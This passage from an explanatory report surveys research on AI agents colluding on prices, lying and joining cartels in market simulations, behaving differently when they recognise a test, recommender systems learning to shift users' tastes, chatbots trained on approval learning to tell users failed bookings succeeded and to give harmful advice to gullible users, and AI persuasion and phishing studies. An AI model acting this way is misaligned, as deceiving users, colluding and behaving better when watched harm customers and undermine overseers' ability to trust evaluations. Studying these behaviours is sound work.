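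Language models can also keep prices high without communicating with each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent could see past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself between rounds. The agents settled on prices well above the competitive level, even though no prompt mentioned collusion.

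Small changes in the prompt's wording affected the prices the agents set. One version told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and another reminded them that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the warning about profitability. The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars, and an agent charged more when the economists inserted such a concern into its notes.

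The difference between these experiments matters legally because the auction and vending-machine agents left a written record of their agreements, which competition authorities could prosecute, while Fish and colleagues' agents colluded tacitly and left no such record.

### Why the models behave this way

The prompts account for part of the misconduct. An agent whose prompt says "do whatever it takes" may reasonably infer that its owner will tolerate some lying. The auction prompts told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which could suggest that the agent wasn't responsible for following the rules. Instructions can also improve behaviour, as the reminder did for Sonnet and the specific ban on insider trading did for GPT-4. The auction experiment did not include an explicit ban on price fixing, which its write-up lists as the obvious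 next test.

But the prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because models given the same assignment behave differently. GPT-6 Astra ran its vending machine honestly, and GPT-6 Sol did not. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, while its successor repeatedly refused to join them.

Such differences between closely related models suggest that training is the cause. Andon Labs suggests that models behave badly if their training rewarded it, and then look for ways to avoid seeing themselves as bad. A model that has learned to pursue a high score could well treat a rule as an obstacle. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it without knowing what the training rewarded. Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud even when pressed. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend on how easily others could detect an act, not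 on how much harm the act would do.

Poor rule-following is the best explanation for the rejected orders in ReguSim and probably for Sonnet's trades with itself. It does not explain why Opus 5.5 multiplied a whole price list by 0.79. Whether a violation is accidental or deliberate matters less to someone who relies on a market than to the designer, because accidental wash trades inflate the apparent volume just as deliberate ones do. The remedies differ, however, since better arithmetic would stop the mistakes but might make the lies more convincing.

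The hardest explanation to assess is that the models recognize they are in a game. People who would never cheat a customer will bluff at poker, and a model may likewise see no harm in cheating customers it thinks are imaginary. Fable 5 reasoned this way when it considered not paying a customer, because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If so, Vending-Bench exaggerates how badly the same model would treat real people.

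Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, recognised the vending test and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were part of the test. It placed only small orders, haggled weakly and ranked twelfth.

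An experiment outside markets suggests how much an agent's behaviour could depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because the work took a couple of days and covers one task. If trading agents react in the same way, a model that follows the rules in a simulated market may still break them in a market it believes is real.

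## Do systems trained on clicks and approval learn to manipulate their users?

In simulations, recommender systems have learned to push users towards tastes that are easier to serve, and chatbots have learned to lie to users who reward them for it. Experiments on real platforms show that a feed can change what people think, but nobody has shown that a recommender learned to change its users to earn more clicks later.

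A trading agent profits from whoever is on the other side of a trade, but a recommender or chatbot may deal with the same person many times, and its reward depends on how that person reacts. It can increase its reward by serving the person better or by changing what the person wants.

### Why changing a taste can pay

Suppose a video app makes two recommendations to a user and earns a point for each click. The user clicks on cooking videos half the time. At first, they click on political videos 40% of the time, but this rises to 70% after the app has shown them one. Two cooking videos earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point on average, while two political videos earn 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1.

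A system that maximises only the next click recommends cooking first. One that also counts later clicks recommends politics first if it gives the second click more than half the weight of the first. (This weight appears in the Q-learning rule, where Dou and colleagues write it as ρ and many others as γ.) Over ten recommendations, politics gets 6.7 clicks, compared with 5 for cooking.

If a system's only data about a user are clicks, its calculations are the same whether the user has discovered a new interest or got hooked on something they would rather not watch.

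### Polarising users to please them later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines this worry. In its causal diagram, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. It can get a click, as the designers intend, or it can lead to more clicks later by changing the user's interests, which the system cannot observe. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can increase its reward in the second way. The system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if nobody's interests could change. The definition is broad enough to also cover a system that introduced people to jazz because they would enjoy it later.

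In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system recommends 30 political articles in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. When partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

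Thirty left-wing articles would earn an average of 12 clicks from the strong left user if the chance of a click stayed the same. If each right-wing article multiplied the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.1 (an invented figure), seven right-wing articles would raise that chance to its maximum. Showing those seven first and then 23 left-wing articles would earn about 18 clicks on average, with 0.7 from the right-wing articles and 17.25 from the left-wing ones.

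A Q-learning agent learned a plan of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent about a quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for another quarter, and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It showed the centrist user the articles that user already liked. It went through the same three phases with partisan users it had not been trained on.

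The middle phase is hard to explain except as tampering, because the articles recommended then earned few clicks. But the agent earned only about as many clicks overall as a simple rule that chose articles at random for the first ten recommendations, then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the agent kept settling on tampering when a safer policy would have done nearly as well. However, the comparison isn't clean, because about a third of the rule's random articles came from the opposing side, which accidentally polarised users too.

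The simulation shows that if recommendations can polarise users, an algorithm can find and use that effect from clicks alone, without direct information about what users believe. It is not evidence that recommenders polarise real people, because its designers built the effect in.

### Which preferences should a recommender respect?

If tampering comes from the incentive, one remedy is to change the incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tries this. It represents a user's preferences u and an item x as lists of numbers. The item's value to the user is u·x, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is high when the item suits the user. An ordinary recommender maximises this value under whatever preferences the user has at the time, so its objective does not penalise it for replacing those preferences.

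The penalised recommender maximises a sum instead:

score = u_now·x + ν₁ × (u_start·x) + ν₂ × (u_natural·x)

Here u_start represents the user's initial preferences, and u_natural represents those the user would have developed with a feed of random items. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the terms for these preferences count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. A recommender can no longer score well by giving people new tastes and then satisfying them, because its choices must also suit their initial and natural preferences.

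Carroll and colleagues simulated users who were more predictable when they held certain preferences, which created an incentive for a recommender to steer people towards those preferences. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that their feed made easy to satisfy. The table shows the average value of the recommendations over a session, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | "Natural" preferences |
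|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but judged by the users' original preferences, its recommendations were worthless. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement by 30%, to below even the short-sighted system's level. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies that depend on advertising would agree.

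A real platform cannot observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. A penalised recommender trained with this model scored a total of 15.5 on the three measures, almost as high as the 16.1 for one trained on the true preferences. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, at 7.2 instead of 3.4, but still correctly ranked it below the penalised one.

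The harder problem is deciding which preferences deserve respect. Using people's original preferences penalises a system whenever someone learns to like something new. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently but rarely sees any in their feed because it relies on an outdated profile. A random feed is also a strange standard. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to know how tastes would develop in someone who could see and absorb everything, but no such person exists.

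*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in one step and over a whole period. This avoids having to judge which changes are good. But the limits are measured from a baseline, and the paper concedes that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

### What real feeds do to people

Researchers have tested a simpler question on real people, which is whether the ranking makes any difference to them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

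The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 SD. (Social scientists usually call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.) The algorithm's tweets also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. When asked whether they wanted to see these tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD.

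Twitter's tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking algorithm. If people react to political posts they say they don't want, the ranking may be partly bypassing their judgment. But people can be wrong about what they want, or give the answer that sounds better. A feed built from the tweets users said they wanted was less angry, but mostly because it left out the other side's tweets and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

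Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment that looked for lasting effects during the 2020 US election. Researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. In *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary on this and three related studies, Garcia (2023) wrote that the results showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

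A later experiment on X suggests why nothing happened. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

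Switching the algorithmic feed on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off moved views by only 0.02 SD, and not in a liberal direction. The published figures imply a margin of error of less than 0.05 SD, so the experiment would have detected a liberal shift of 0.12 SD.

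The accounts that people followed probably explain much of this difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists, more conservative posts, and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%). Posts from those accounts also appear in a chronological feed, so someone who turns the algorithm off still sees much of the content it led them to. The Facebook and Instagram experiment only tested turning the algorithm off, which had no political effect on X either, so the two results agree.

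The asymmetry may have other causes. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in personality from those who hadn't, although adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result. Most of the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents. X in 2023, with its owner and political content, may also not resemble other platforms.

Neither switch affected how warmly people felt towards the parties, but researchers have shifted those feelings by reranking feeds themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes in the X feeds of 1,256 people. They moved these posts up or down for ten days during the 2024 campaign. According to Northeastern University, people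 who saw more of these posts felt about 2 points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ranking algorithms designed to improve people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The necessary browser extension was kept for at least a week by 9,386 people. Over about six months, the algorithms reduced polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations on average. These experiments directly targeted hostility between the parties. X's own algorithm changes many things at once, including adding more entertainment, so its effects unsurprisingly appeared in outcomes other than polarisation.

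### Chatbots that learn whom to deceive

A chatbot can earn approval more directly than a feed because it writes its own messages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards well-rated replies and away from badly rated ones, then collected new ratings.

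The model started out almost entirely well behaved and changed within a few rounds of training. When a flight booking failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked being told about it. It also learned to agree with users' most extreme political opinions, and in therapy-like chats it encouraged drug use, violence and theft when users wanted that encouragement.

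Most real people would not reward a therapist for harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy chats gullible and gave them background details that hinted at this. The model learned to give harmful advice to the gullible users and proper advice to everyone else. It did so even when the details did not reveal who was gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

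An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 2% of users are gullible. Suppose also that responsible advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users but only 30% of gullible ones, and that harmful advice gets a thumbs-up from 90% of gullible users. If everyone gets responsible advice, overall approval is 79.0%. Switching to harmful advice for the gullible users raises it to 80.2%. Training would reward that switch, even though a company would hardly notice the change in its average approval.

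Standard tests would not reveal the problem either, since the models trained with users of whom 2% were gullible scored the same on tests of flattery and toxicity as before training. Adding conventional safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but it also led the chatbot in the booking task to switch from lying about bookings to trying to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather.

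None of this required long-term planning. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became too unstable to produce more harm. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses its users already had.

The main doubt is whether real people have the same weaknesses. Language models played all the users, and *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users have quirks that a model in training can exploit, such as agreeing with a chatbot's mistakes. Williams and colleagues argue that only a few real users need to resemble the gullible ones. That is plausible, but a real company's model would also have to identify those users from far more varied cues.

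Training on approval has since become more practical. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) describes training assistants to maximise the average rating a simulated user gives over a whole conversation. This worked better than using a separate model as judge and took much less computing. Dropping the separate judge also removes an outside check on whether the user should have been pleased.

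Some products people use show signs of the milder version. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. But some behavior that looks like flattery is harmless. When Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, compared replies with equivalent substance, people preferred the more receptive ones and expected others to listen to them more. A chatbot trained on approval may therefore learn good manners as well as deceit, and counting warm phrases will not distinguish the two.

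### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Companies and campaigns could train models on their audiences' choices in the same way. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each message, and each model learned from the version the majority preferred. A second method also trained the models to predict the simulated audience's comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

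The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's share of wins against the untrained model, minus the 50% it would win if training made no difference. Another language model judged whether messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins (points) | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
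| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78, and one pitch included a made-up silicone case.

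Some of the increases are tiny in absolute terms. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's 40% rise in misleading sales pitches amounts to about four more pitches. Its social media result is much more solid, at about 49 posts instead of 17. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised deception by 5.7%, while the one that raised deception by 14.0% gained 5.9 points in sales.

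El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So at least in sales, what the model learned from simulated customers worked on real people. The share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 percentage points after training, so even if every additional misleading pitch won a sale, they would explain about 0.3 points of a gain of roughly 6. Unless the judge missed many subtler deceptions, most of the improvement came from better salesmanship, and the extra lies were a by-product.

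That makes the problem easier to solve than the title suggests, because a company could filter out false claims and keep most of its sales. The problem would be harder to solve on social media, where the additional disinformation could account for up to 3 of Qwen's 7.5 points.

### Has a deployed system learned to manipulate its users?

The field experiments don't show that these systems learn to manipulate users, because an algorithm can change people without having learned to. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one. A system that only promotes popular posts could have shifted users' opinions if conservative activists happened to write posts that people reacted to. The owner's preferences could have had the same effect. X's published method scores posts by the reactions it predicts, which wouldn't obviously favor a post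 that gets fewer clicks now but leads to more later.

Other systems learn from what users do after a recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a ranking system that learns, for example, from whether users go down a "rabbit hole" of related posts. In long-running tests on real users, it increased engagement and retention. Learning from later behavior creates the incentive in the two-step example, but people may also have come back because the recommendations were better. Full reinforcement learning is harder to adopt, and *RecoMind* (2025) describes switching to it from existing methods as costly and risky.

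A company's testing can also have the same effect as planning by its algorithm. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test new ranking algorithms partly by whether users return. If engineers try many versions and keep the one that brings the most people back, they may select one that works by forming habits, even though neither they nor the algorithm set out to do so.

Even a clear change in someone's feed does not prove that their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that temporarily showed users more of one kind of content. The recommender learned from their reactions, so their feeds stayed different afterwards. The users may have liked such content all along, but the system had rarely shown it to them and so had little data on their reactions to it.

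A platform could apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering by training a second copy of its recommender on simulated users whose tastes never change, then checking where the two copies disagree. The most suspicious cases would be those in which the real system keeps recommending items despite evidence that the user dislikes them. A system that is only exploring should stop after enough failures, whereas one that is tampering would continue because those recommendations lead to later clicks on other items.

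## How far can AI systems change what people believe and choose?

When researchers tell a current language model to argue for a political position, a short text conversation moves the average person's opinion by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Most of that change wears off within months, and the effect nearly disappears when the model has to work its arguments into conversations about other topics. Shoppers who ask a chatbot for a recommendation are easier to steer. Almost all of these experiments measure how well models can persuade when told to.

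### What a ten-point effect means

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with the model. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

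The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If people who talked to the model average 62 at the end and the control group averages 53, the effect is 9 percentage points. The control group is needed because people often give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice.

The average effect in these experiments was 9.4 points. Everyone may have moved by about 9 points, or 18% of people may have moved by about 50 points while the rest didn't move, so the average doesn't show how many people changed sides. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the initial change. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message.

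Hackenburg and colleagues varied several things that might make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

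Tailoring messages to each person's profile had the smallest effect on persuasion, although it is what many people fear most. Selecting the most persuasive replies had a much larger effect and made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator therefore doesn't need the best model to have a strong effect.

### Facts, some of them false

Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but they also tended to get a larger share of those claims wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. In conversations with that combination, models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or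 between six and seven false claims per conversation. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one false claim per conversation.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods in El and Zou's sales pitches were similarly a by-product of training to win customers. Listeners still end up misinformed, and this can happen simply because an operator asked the model for as many facts as possible.

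### Voters, conspiracy theories and personal data

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but they changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

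The models were told to be truthful but still made inaccurate claims, and did so unevenly, according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). Participants also knew the model would try to persuade them, which campaigns do not always make clear. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that newer models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though the size of the advantage varied by model.

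Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Across nine trials, such conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). But in an experiment cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

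A well-known debate experiment seems to contradict the finding that personal data hardly help. Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents facts such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive, with a margin of error from about 56% to 72%. An even contest would give 50%. Without the personal data, GPT-4 did about as well as the humans. Gizmodo wrongly reported the 64.4% figure as GPT-4 being 64.4% more persuasive. The study spread its 900 people over 12 conditions, so the much larger British experiments give a better estimate of what personal data add.

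### Against skilled humans

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
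|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own debates. Afterwards, they used more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

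The AI won mostly because it wrote more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The advantage may therefore be much smaller in speech, where neither people nor AI can deliver 300 words almost instantly.

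The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought that partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain by participants trying to please the researchers. But the remaining effect is too small to support the idea that one good conversation permanently changes someone's mind.

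### Giving, shopping and investing

Researchers have also studied what people do with money, because rating an opinion on a scale requires no sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence. A conversation with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

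Success at changing opinions does not predict success at changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on donations and on signatures for real petitions in tests of 14,779 people, but no correlation between those effects and the effects on attitudes. Supplying information changed attitudes but didn't seem to help persuade people to act. AI advice also doesn't always change what people do with money. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers recruited three groups of 150 people to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. One group discussed the decision with an AI model, one with another person and one with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed the split.

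The strongest commercial result comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, and secretly chose a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest. The detection score in the table is the average share of correct answers when participants named the promoted books, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

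| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing a search engine with a chatbot made little difference to how many sponsored books people bought unless the chatbot was instructed to sell them. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the effect only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance. A chatbot that hid its intent sold a third fewer sponsored books than one that didn't, but still almost twice as many as the search engine.

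It is less clear how much this harmed anyone. Afterwards, people could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. The chatbot mostly steered people between books they valued about equally. A wrong choice of mortgage or medicine would do far more harm.

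AI investment advice also changes people's choices, though they follow it only partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on the result. They then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio from a 2024 OpenAI model and could revise their choice. The final portfolios of the two groups differed by about 37% as much as the two recommendations did. That is roughly the product of three figures: 81% of people revised their choice, 95% of those moved towards the advice, and they moved about half of the way to it. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their return for that risk. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

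Nobody tried to mislead the Korean employees, but a study by Akbulut and colleagues of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India came closer to doing so. In its investment task, Gemini 3 Pro pushed people towards either a safe or a risky fund, while a comparison group read cards that were just as one-sided. People who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to reverse their preference and to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy. The model did best in finance and worst in health, where the cards were unusually convincing.

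### Fraud

Fraudsters need only a few people to respond. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, so they may have been more careful than usual. Clicking is only the first step in a fraud. The study shows that AI-written emails can get some older people to click, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it does not show that AI makes scam emails more effective.

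*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI with a human operator in romance-baiting, a scam in which the scammer builds a relationship over weeks before steering the victim to a fake investment. People trusted the AI more than the human, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operator. Today's scam compounds depend on trafficked or coerced workers who manage dozens of chats at once. An AI that does the job at least as well would remove the limit that this reliance on human workers places on the number of victims.

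### When people can ignore the message

Most of these experiments paid people for their attention, which is a serious weakness because people outside a study can close the chat or never raise the subject. Apart from a covert experiment on Reddit, researchers have rarely tested persuasion on people in their daily lives.

Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

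Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly income. The 1-point shift could have been due to chance.

One reason was that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of users had come across the subject of basic income. The researchers then raised the share to 60% by adding economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. But low exposure wasn't the only reason, because even people who received the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also brief, with 54 words about basic income in a typical chat, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

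Users rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more users.

Velez and colleagues may still have underestimated what a determined company could do, since they only changed the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. But they also made persuasion easier than in real life by paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week and picking an issue on which few Americans have firm views.

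The shopping experiment looks so different partly because shoppers ask for a recommendation, and the chatbot didn't have to wait for an opening or change the subject to give one. Covert steering is therefore likely to work best where people already want advice on what to choose.

### From one conversation to an electorate

To have any effect on a population, a message must first reach people and then persuade them, and the change must last until they act:

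effect on the population = share reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign gets 5% of 10 million voters, or 500,000 people, to have an openly persuasive conversation one month before a referendum. If the effect is 21 percentage points, as in Velez and colleagues' hypothetical vote, 105,000 of them change sides. If 40% of the effect survives the month, as in the 2025 British experiments, 42,000 of those votes remain, or 0.42% of the total. The gap between the two sides moves by twice that, 0.84 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. If the conversations take place ten months earlier and only 15% of the effect survives, about 16,000 votes remain.

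This could decide a very close vote, but the calculation uses a high estimate for each figure. Few voters are as open to persuasion about a famous candidate as about a basic income, and Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments that found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. A rival campaign with the same technology could cancel out much of the gain. Reaching half a million people is also hard. In a sample of American conversations with Claude from September 2026, only about 0.5% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

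*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

By the same formula, even a tiny effect can matter when a company already has a large audience. If half of the 10 million voters used one company's chatbot and covert persuasion changed the votes of 1% of them, that would be 50,000 votes, more than the open campaign won. The 1% figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

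### What models do without being told

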